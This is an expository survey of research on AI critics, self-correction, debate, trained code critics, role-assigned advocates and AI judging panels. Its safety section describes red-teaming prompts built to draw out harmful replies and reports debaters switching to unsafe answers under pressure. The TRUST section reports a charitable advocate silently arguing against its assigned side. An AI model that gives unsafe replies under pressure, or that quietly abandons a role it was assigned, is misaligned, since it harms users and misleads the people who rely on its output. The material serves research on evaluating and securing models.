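A critic has a narrower job than a debater. It comments on one draft, which a writer then revises. In the simplest version, the same model writes a draft, criticises it when instructed to, and writes a new draft with the criticism in its context. The loop can run once or several times.

Correcting a wrong draft this way requires finding that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 repaired an error without locating it correctly. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. When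 prompted to find problems with this answer, it identified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which comes from the question and is correct. Its revised answer was $24, which is right.

### Two results from 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, ran the loop on seven tasks for up to four rounds. Examples in the prompt showed the critic how to write specific comments that proposed a change. In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and the critic suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. The writer could read all the earlier drafts and comments. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

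| Task | Measure | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share preferred | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The gains were large on style and long lists of requirements, but close to zero on mathematics. When ChatGPT was the critic, its feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the first answers were wrong.

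Huang and colleagues tested the loop on questions with one right answer. In one version, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. In the other, a program used the answer key to stop the loop once the answer was right.

| Task and model | First answer | After two reviews | Two reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
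| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task, so its loss on common sense was four questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and its loss on common sense was very large. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so telling the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

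The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look, because blind guessing could produce most of the gain on common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so two guesses among the remaining four would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and raise its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key. Earlier studies that reported large benefits from self-correction had used answer keys in this way.

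### How the two results fit together

The mathematics results of the two studies look different, but in both, the model could not reliably tell correct working from incorrect. Madaan and colleagues' critic approved nearly everything, so almost nothing changed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the critic raised more objections, and GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

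As in a debate, reviewing improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, which is harder when most first answers are right. If GPT-4's reviews change one in twenty of its right answers in mathematics to wrong ones, it loses 4.8 percentage points, more than the 4.5 it could gain by correcting all its wrong answers.

On writing tasks, the critic can often identify what is missing, because it is easier to check whether a paragraph includes a required word such as "bicycle" than whether a chain of reasoning holds. A model can also judge tone fairly well, and many different answers can satisfy a reader's preference.

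Still, some of the gain on writing tasks came from better instructions. In the task with required concepts, the original prompt did not clearly say to include all of them, while in the feedback step the model checked for missing ones. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67% over seven calls in the original experiment. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the concepts, it covered 81.8% in a single call. Running the same critic on those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

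So a test of a critic should put everything the critic knows about the task into the writer's first prompt. The comments themselves can still matter. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with general ones. When the task was to make programs faster, the difference was only 1.5 points.

### Finding without repairing, and the reverse

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the three abilities separately. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many answers it had not identified as wrong. Some of this apparent self-correction may just be the result of trying again, since a second attempt sometimes gives the right answer without any diagnosis, much as in the gift-bag problem.

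GPT-3.5's high detection rate also means little without the share of correct answers the model rejects, because a critic that objected to every answer would detect 100% of errors.

The models had trouble locating errors. When they received their own guesses about where the error was, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A wrong location may be worse than none because the writer revises a sound step and leaves the faulty one in place.

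The most accurate model in the study, a DeepSeek model, got 94% of its first answers right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. This doesn't necessarily make it a worse critic, because its few errors are probably on the hardest problems, where another attempt by the same model is least likely to succeed.

### Newer models

Reasoning models already check their work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to find. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that these models, unlike ordinary ones, have little or no blind spot for their own errors. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that further rounds of self-correction improved DeepSeek-V3's results only marginally while using more computation. It classes V3 as a reasoning model because V3's training drew on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, but other studies use V3 as the ordinary model to compare with R1. The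 V3 result is therefore weaker evidence about models trained to reason at length.

Repeated critique and revision can still help. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) tested a method in which the model works out an abstract version of the task before correcting its answer. Several models became more accurate over successive rounds, with most of the gain in the first few. Correction without outside feedback was slower and achieved less.

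*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports that self-critique works less well when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that it cannot supply facts the model lacks.

### Several critics in place of one

One response to shared blind spots is to use several critics with different instructions. *MAR* (Multi-Agent Reflexion), by Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), extends an earlier method called Reflexion, in which a model attempts a task and an evaluator reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

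Ozer and colleagues found that these notes often repeated the original mistake, and some made it worse. In one programming task, the model had to write a function that sums the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, it concluded from the function's name, "double_the_difference", that it should double the difference between the elements.

Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single note-writer with a panel of critics and a judge. For questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the critics are a Verifier, a Skeptic, a Logician and a Creative thinker. For programming, they are a Senior Engineer, a QA Engineer and a Code Reviewer. Each critic writes a diagnosis, the critics discuss their diagnoses for up to two rounds, and the judge combines the discussion into one note for the next attempt. GPT-3.5 fills every role.

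| Test | One attempt | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard questions from HotPotQA | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval programming problems | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain is three questions on HotPotQA and about ten problems in programming. However, Ozer and colleagues describe a limit of two attempts per problem for Reflexion and three for the panel, so the extra attempt could account for much of the programming gain. The panel also needed about three times as many calls, roughly 300 to 400 per task.

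The experiment didn't include a panel of critics without personas or a version of Reflexion with three times the calls, so it can't show what the personas contributed. GPT-4 solved 81.7% of the programming problems in one attempt, which makes a better model a strong alternative to a panel of weaker ones.

The critics also had help from an outside evaluator. They started work only after it had reported a failure, so they never had to decide whether an answer was wrong and could not spoil an answer it had accepted. The results are about locating and repairing errors, a different test from the one GPT-4 failed in 2023.

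### Debate and self-critique on safety

Critics can also review whether a reply is safe. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gave models prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The prompts came from HarmBench, which contains direct requests for harmful content, and CoSafe, which contains less direct requests made over a conversation. In the most successful design, three small open models answered over three rounds while a fourth model, acting as a Socratic questioner, asked them for evidence and clarification.

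After a debate that included an unsafe reply, another model wrote a lesson about what had gone wrong. In later debates, a program supplied the most relevant lessons to the debaters. Another version turned the lessons into guardrails, rules that reject matching requests before any debater sees them. In the self-critique baseline, a model revised its own reply according to human-written safety rules.

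The figures below show the share of replies that Llama Guard, a model for classifying unsafe text, marked unsafe. Each pair gives the results for two teams of three models.

| Method | HarmBench | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 38.7% / 44.4% | 7.4% / 8.1% |
| Revising own reply, no rules | 32.9% / 37.0% | 7.0% / 7.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% / 8.3% | 8.1% / 11.2% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% / 28.9% | 4.5% / 5.8% |
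| Debate with stored lessons | 15.2% / 6.4% | 3.1% / 3.4% |
| Debate with guardrails | 3.6% / 0.2% | 2.5% / 0.8% |

Asad and colleagues argue that the benefit of debate does not come only from extra computation. Models wrote about 35% fewer tokens per turn in self-critique than in debate, so the researchers added revisions until the total output nearly matched. Self-critique still did worse than three rounds of debate, and Qwen needed up to nine revisions to come close. The comparison accounts for the tokens the models wrote, but not for those debaters had to read in one another's replies.

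The table makes the claim harder to accept as a claim about debate itself. On HarmBench, debate without stored lessons produced more unsafe replies than self-critique for all six models. Debate did better there only with the lessons, which self-critique did not have. Llama Guard also both chose which replies the lessons would cover and scored the results, so the debaters may partly have learned to satisfy Llama Guard. A fairer comparison would give self-critique the same lessons. On CoSafe, debate did better than self-critique even without them.

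Asad and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human labels on a sample and judged it reliable. But they acknowledge that automated safety scoring can miss subtle harms, and they advise against high-stakes use without thorough human oversight and outside audits. They also note that debaters that share a flawed belief may be unable to correct one another, so they kept the evaluator separate. Debate also made some replies less safe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies, then wrote unsafe ones as the other debaters pressed them for more.

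### False alarms

A critic can do damage by objecting to correct drafts. In an invented example, a model writes 100 price calculations like the one for the coat, and 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One critic is told to find the fault in each draft, while another is allowed to approve a draft. The model revises every draft that a critic flags. Among the drafts it revises, it fixes two thirds of the wrong ones but spoils a quarter of the right ones.

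| | Told to find the fault | Free to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Right drafts flagged, out of 90 | 36 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 6 | 4 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 9 | 1 |
| Right answers after revision | 87 | 93 |

The first critic finds more of the errors but makes the answers worse overall. Right drafts greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a moderate rate of false alarms means that it flags more right drafts than wrong ones. If only one draft in 100 were wrong, the same critic would flag about 40 right drafts for each wrong one.

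A critic that reviews the same work repeatedly can run out of real problems to report. storaged (2026), a project that develops storage software for Linux, had a model review its code, fixed the problems and ran the review again. At first, each new run found more problems, including a function that reported the wrong error message. By the last run, the model found almost no real problems, and false alarms and trivial complaints outnumbered the new ones it did find.

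A critic's instructions can reduce the pressure to object. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to reply "No errors found" if the answer is sound. It also forbids the critic to write a new answer. But neutral wording doesn't always prevent a review from lowering accuracy. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo that its answer could be correct or incorrect, and its accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one review.

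RedDebate included a "Devil" critic that rejected every reply, safe or not, and an "Angel" that supported every reply. In the team that Asad and colleagues examined, this arrangement led debaters to switch from safe to unsafe replies more often than the other debates did. It still lowered the team's overall error rate because the debaters also abandoned many unsafe replies.

### A trained critic working with people

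OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so training can reward errors that the raters miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to help raters find errors in code.

Researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three tries. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a critic by rewarding the kinds of critique the contractors preferred. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

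Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library being used. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat the models, but regard these contractors as typical of the reviewers OpenAI employed.

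Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, the published accounts give a 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques, but the paper's abstract compares them with human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compares them with ChatGPT's.

The models also raised many more false alarms than people did. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also made more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and selected one using a score that combined predicted quality with a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

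Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique when writing their own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though more than critiques written by people working alone did. Other reviewers preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. The contractors were rejecting wrong criticism, which the writer in a self-correction loop does badly.

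CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was evidently good at picking out answers worth a second look, though most of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

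The experiment used short pieces of code and did not test whether better critiques led to a better ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes made mistakes because they believed critiques describing bugs that did not exist.

### What an external check changes

Running code gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In a loop with code tests, the model writes a function and a test program runs it on inputs with known results. If a test fails, the model receives the input, the expected result and the actual result, then revises the function. The loop stops when every test passes.

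The tests detect errors for the model and help to locate them. They also protect correct drafts, because the model doesn't revise a function that passes. Suppose 60% of first drafts are correct and each revision repairs a fifth of the remaining failures. Since no correct drafts are lost, accuracy rises to 68% after one round and 74.4% after two. Huang and colleagues note that self-correction does work with this kind of feedback. Madaan and colleagues likewise found that gains on mathematics grew from almost nothing to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

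Tests cover only the cases someone has thought of, and a critic can suggest more. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that text. The code would pass tests that tried one file inside the folder and one in a completely different place. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name could also pass the check, and a programmer can confirm this by testing a path that begins "/safedir_old". If a criticism like this is wrong, the programmer runs one extra test and leaves the code unchanged.

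OpenAI's later code reviewer combines the two. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared GPT-5 reviewing only the changed lines with GPT-5 able to read the whole project and run code. With the extra access, the model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues also set out when a comment is worth showing to a programmer. Its expected value is the chance that it is right times the harm it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm from a false alarm. For example, suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with a 20% chance of being right has a value of 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes. At 60%, the value is 36 − 10 − 2 = 24 minutes. They therefore accepted that the reviewer would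 miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms.

The code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Even so, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that the writer had produced entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% for code written by people. A programmer may act on a mistaken comment, so these rates measure usefulness rather than accuracy. They suggest that a separate review can still help a reasoning model, at least when the reviewer can inspect the project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers may start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

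An external check can also be wrong. In the HotPotQA tests, the evaluator compared answers word for word with the answer key. One question asked for a brewery in Escondido, California. The model correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the evaluator rejected this because the key was "Stone Brewing". After several rounds of criticism, the model was still searching for a different brewery when it reached its step limit.

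Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. In 2026, AI systems produced long proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). The checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and results already proved. A critic may propose a different route or help repair a step that fails, but its arguments have no effect on whether the checker accepts a given proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

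## An advocate told to argue one side

An advocate must argue its side whatever the merits. If it doesn't, anyone relying on the exchange gets fewer perspectives than the system was designed to provide. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured role fidelity, or how well a model does what its assigned role requires, in a system that grades political statements.

### Three readers of a political statement

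The system, called TRUST, grades each statement from A to E. Three advocates read the statement, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. An earlier paper by Dietrich, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), explains that a charitable reader takes a statement in its strongest plausible form. Each advocate writes its reasons and gives three scores from −2 to +2, for factual argument (Logos), respect for others (Ethos) and emotional appeal (Pathos). A fixed formula turns the scores into the grade. If the advocates' scores differ widely, each reads the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own while staying in role, as *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes.

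Dietrich tested 30 English statements, such as "Higher corporate taxes reduce business investment and slow economic growth in the long run." Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first fact-checked each statement five times, and the advocates received a combined report. Each advocate then assessed every statement five times, producing 150 texts per role.

Another model, Mistral Large, classified the reasoning in each text as an attempt to legitimise the statement, an attempt to delegitimise it, or neither.

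| Assigned role and model | Classified as critical | As balanced | As charitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 24 | 6 |
| Balanced, GPT-5.2 | 17 | 133 | 0 |
| Charitable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 66 | 15 |

The charitable advocate kept to its role in only 10% of its texts. It argued against the statement in almost half, which left TRUST with two critics and no defender on many statements.

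### The epistemic floor effect

The instructions explain much of this. The charitable advocate's prompt told it to consider good intentions and to score generously when in doubt, but a strict rule gave the fact-check priority over the role. When the fact-check contradicted a statement, the advocate mostly followed the rule instead of defending the statement. Dietrich calls this the epistemic floor effect, in which the charitable advocate stops defending statements whose factual support is below some level.

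Dietrich then relaxed the rule, telling the advocate to acknowledge contradictions but still look for a valid core or an understandable intention, and not to let the fact-check override its charitable stance. Claude's role fidelity rose to 39%. This was a separate test of one role at a time, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the rise. The next table shows how often advocates kept to their roles in these tests, according to the Logos score they gave the statement.

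| Logos score | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | – | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 31% | 78% |
| 0 | 51% | 58% | 0% (two texts) |
| +1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| +2 | – | – | 0% |

Dietrich concludes that the floor is genuine, because Claude never defended a statement it had scored at −1, even under the relaxed rule. However, each advocate chose the score and wrote the text in the same run, so an advocate that found nothing to defend would naturally give a low score and write a critical text. The table therefore shows only that the scores and texts agree, not that the fact-check determined both. The number of contradictions in the fact-check would have been a more independent measure.

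The critical advocate had the opposite problem and often endorsed statements that the evidence supported. One such statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a mainstream view in economics. Gemini defended it in two of five runs.

Both advocates abandoned their roles completely when they judged that the facts were against them. For the critic, those were statements scored at +1 or +2, and Gemini kept to the critical role in none of 54 texts about them. Dietrich also argues that facts constrain the charitable role more than the critical one, because the critic still kept to its role 78% of the time at a score of −1. But that score means the facts are against the statement, so they support the critic.

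### Models and languages

Dietrich also compared Claude and Mistral as charitable advocates in two languages, with fact-checks from Gemini or from Perplexity, an AI search service. All these tests used the relaxed rule.

| Statements and fact-checker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| English, Gemini | 39% | 67% |
| English, Perplexity | 45% | 59% |
| German, Gemini | 48% | 68% |
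| German, Perplexity | 33% | 69% |

Mistral was ahead in every row, and its failures were milder. With English statements and Gemini's fact-checks, it argued against the statement in 15 of 144 texts. Dietrich's drift figures imply that Claude did so in about 57 of 150. But Mistral was also the classifier, so it was judging its own texts. Dietrich had chosen it for that role because it was not one of the three original advocates, but in this comparison it was an advocate too.

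Mistral also scored more generously. It gave a Logos score of −1 in 22% of its English assessments, while Claude did so in about half of its assessments. Generous scoring is part of the charitable role, so this may be a real advantage, but it could equally come from Mistral interpreting the fact-check less accurately.

The language made little difference to Mistral. Claude's fidelity on German statements fell by 15 points when Perplexity replaced Gemini, perhaps because Perplexity found 2.5 contradictions per statement and Gemini only 1.3. Dietrich's significance tests treat the 150 texts in each condition as independent, although they are five runs on each of 30 statements. Some statements got a charitable reading every time and others never did, so the true uncertainty is much larger. The German set also contained some different statements, so the effect of language is hard to separate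 from that of content.

The subject mattered more. On economic policy and contested research questions in English, Claude kept to the charitable role about half the time. On ideological statements, it did so only 18% of the time, compared with 66% for Mistral. All ten ideological statements are positions common on the American right, such as tariffs, photo ID for voters and an end to federal diversity programmes. The category has no left-wing statements, so the test can't show whether Claude was reacting to the political direction or to something else. Anyone building a system to grade political speech would need to find out, because otherwise the model might abandon the role of defender more often for one side than the other.

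### Whether the advocate should give way

One of the 30 statements is that electric vehicles "are already carbon-neutral over their full lifecycle compared to combustion engines". Taken literally, this is false, because making the car and generating its electricity both cause emissions. A charitable advocate could admit this and defend the weaker claim that electric cars usually emit less over their lifetimes than combustion cars. That would be better than insisting on carbon neutrality or adding a third critical review.

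It is unclear how the classifier would label such an answer. *Stance Drift* (2026), which examined whether models preserve the position they are given, reports that models may mistake a cautious supporting argument for opposition. Some of the charitable advocate's apparent failures could be classifier errors of this kind, especially since Dietrich reports no comparison of the classifier's labels with human ones.

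Whether the floor is a fault depends on how people use the text. If they read it as the model's assessment, they want an advocate that refuses to defend a refuted claim. If the text is one half of an argument for someone else to judge, switching sides without saying so is a fault, because the judge may think this was the best defense the advocate could give. The averaging in TRUST makes the problem worse, since a reader who sees only the grade can't tell that the charitable advocate has become a critic.

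A reasonable fix is to split the job. The fact-checker would say what is false, and the charitable advocate would give the strongest version of the statement that is consistent with the fact-check, or report that there isn't one. The designer could then measure role fidelity on a task the model can do honestly.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The Catholic Church introduced the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent and ran two experiments to test this.

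Nemeth describes both studies in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract in Spirituality & Health. In the first, people in groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Each person favoured a low sum. The messages they received were pre-written, and in two of the three conditions one supposed member argued for a high sum. The arguments were the same in both of these conditions, but participants were told either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it.

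Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise seems to have made them more one-sided.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured solutions to a management problem. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to believe it. All of them again used the same script. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ in their effect, so even an advocate known to believe the argument was less effective than the sincere dissenter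 when the experimenter had assigned the role.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a test with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement among members made groups less prone to seek only information that supported their favoured option, and it did so more effectively than a devil's advocate. The real dissenters were not reading from a script, so they may also have had better arguments.

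### What carries over to a model

The scripts were identical, so the difference in Nemeth's results came from the audience knowing that someone had assigned the argument. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage or conviction, and that there is little point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting. Both reasons apply at least as strongly when a person reads a model's assigned argument, because the model risks nothing by dissenting and would have argued the other side if asked.

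It is much less clear that they apply when one copy reads another's output, because a program can leave the assignment out of the reader's context. But concealment alone may not make dissent effective. The secretly assigned opponents in Qian's opinion debates rarely got anyone to switch options, though that test had no sincere dissenter for comparison.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research finding that people also tend to argue weakly for views they don't hold. Nemeth's scripts ruled this out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four models moral and political questions repeatedly and in different wordings, and treated a stable answer as the model's prior belief. The models then debated 145 of the questions before a weaker model, sometimes defending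 their own answer and sometimes the opposite.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answer. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the arguments against that model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. This makes it doubtful that models argue badly for positions they would not choose. The debate judge usually favoured the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with 84.5% agreement in debates where both sides wrote at the same time. Models often share opinions, and if the judge shared the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often with their own answers even if their arguments were no better.

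A stable answer is also only a rough indicator of sincerity. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) found that copies of a model that gave in to a unanimous majority could still represent their original premise internally, so what a model writes can differ from what it represents.

A program can easily arrange real disagreement between copies of a model. It collects independent answers from several copies and, when the answers differ, has copies defend the ones they reached. The copies still have no stake in the outcome, but each objection comes from an answer that a copy reached without being told to disagree.

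### AI advocates in human discussions

An AI devil's advocate may still help a group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked. GPT-5, which wasn't told which candidate was best, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

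Without the facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%), both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to members privately. The trial did not test the devil's advocate role separately from the facilitator's other two jobs. Groups with the facilitator also exchanged about 60% more messages of agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously, which a correct decision required. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people to agree, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement.

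In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied people who read simulated debates on controversial topics, such as abortion and universal basic income. Forty university students each explored four topics with a debate system and four with a search engine that showed arguments for and against side by side. In the debate system, GPT-4 invented personas with different professions, and the students could choose which ones spoke. An eye-tracker recorded how long the students looked at text that agreed or disagreed with their prior views.

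The students spent 52.4% of their reading time on opposing arguments with the debates and 54.5% with the search engine, adjusted for the amount of text and the number of personas on each side. Their beliefs moved slightly away from their starting positions with both systems. Neither the difference in reading time nor the difference in belief change was statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues report a buffering effect. When students used the search engine, those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to seek confirming information spent less time on opposing arguments. With the debates, this link largely disappeared. The evidence is weak. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, and the values here were 0.085 for reading time and 0.150 for the number of times students' eyes settled on the text.

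Converting the published coefficients back into shares of reading time also makes the effect look less useful. The figures below assume the three levels of the tendency are coded as 1, 2 and 3, which fits the reported averages.

| Tendency to seek confirming information | Search engine | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 52% |
| Medium | 54% | 52% |
| High | 51% | 52% |

The students with the strongest tendency gained about one point, while the most open-minded lost about five. On these figures, the debates evened out the students' attention mainly by reducing the time open-minded students spent on opposing views.

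Letting students choose their personas may be one reason for the poor result. On average, they picked nearly one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. The analysis also left out sessions in which a student had read only one side, which is the behaviour the system was meant to prevent. Students who picked more opposing personas changed their beliefs more, but they may already have been more willing to change their minds.

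The search engine was a demanding comparison because it also showed both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used an easier comparison, with a single AI adviser, and found that debates made people more accurate about factual claims on COVID-19. Some of the students told Shi and colleagues that the personas were easier to relate to than documents, but others trusted the search engine more because it linked to its sources. They also found that later rounds of debate mostly repeated the earlier ones.

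## Panels of AI judges scoring texts and research papers

Essays, summaries and scientific papers have no answer key, so researchers often have a language model score them. A single AI judge has known biases. It may favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer, or text from its own model family. Designers of judging panels hope that several judges will offset one another's biases.

Most panels follow roughly the same steps:

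1. Each judge receives the text and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means.
2. Each judge writes its reasons and gives its scores separately.
3. If the panel has a discussion, a program shows each judge what the others wrote, and the judge may revise its scores.
4. The program takes the majority verdict or the average score.

Researchers can measure whether AI judges agree with one another, whether they agree with people, and whether they are correct. Suppose two AI judges give an essay 2 out of 5 and two teachers give it 4. The AI judges agree with each other but not with the teachers, yet they may still be right if they marked the essay down for a wrong date that both teachers missed. Most studies of panels measure agreement with people, because human ratings are easier to collect than proof that a rating is right.

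### From one judge to a discussion

The design goes back to *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the default version, two copies of a model with different personas take turns over two rounds, each reading what came before. Chan and colleagues also tried having the copies write simultaneously, so that speaking order couldn't matter, and adding another model to summarise each round. Unlike some debate designs, ChatEval doesn't tell the copies to reach a consensus.

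In one test, the judges decided which of two chatbots had given the better answer to each of 80 open-ended questions. The test compared their decisions with the majority view of three people.

| Method | ChatGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| One judge with FairEval, an earlier calibration method | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| ChatEval | 60.0% | 63.8% |

ChatEval judged five more of the 80 questions correctly than a single judge did when both used ChatGPT, and two more when both used GPT-4. It beat FairEval by one question with each model. The three people scored between 68.8% and 76.3%, but each had helped to set the majority view.

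The other test used replies in 60 conversations. On average, the panel's ratings correlated slightly better with human ratings than a single judge's did (0.552 versus 0.544 for ChatGPT, and 0.684 versus 0.658 for GPT-4). The GPT-4 panel was better than the single GPT-4 judge at rating how natural a reply was, but worse at rating how well it was grounded in facts.

When Chan and colleagues gave both copies of the model the same role description, the panel did no better than one judge. They conclude that different personas are essential. But they ran the models at a temperature of zero, where copies with identical prompts tend to give similar answers. The personas may have helped by adding variety, which random sampling could also have added.

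### Advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) adds more roles, borrowed from a courtroom. The task is again to choose the better of two answers. Advocates argue for each answer, and a judge scores their arguments for relevance, accuracy and reasoning. Five jurors with personas such as "a retired professor of ethics" then read the whole exchange, without knowing who wrote what, and vote independently. The judge's scores break any tie.

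D3 comes in two versions. In the parallel version, three advocates for each answer write at the same time, and the judge scores their combined case once. In the version with rounds, each answer has one advocate, who reads the opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback before writing again. GPT-4-Turbo filled every role in the main tests. These are the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions:

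| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, parallel | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, with rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 |

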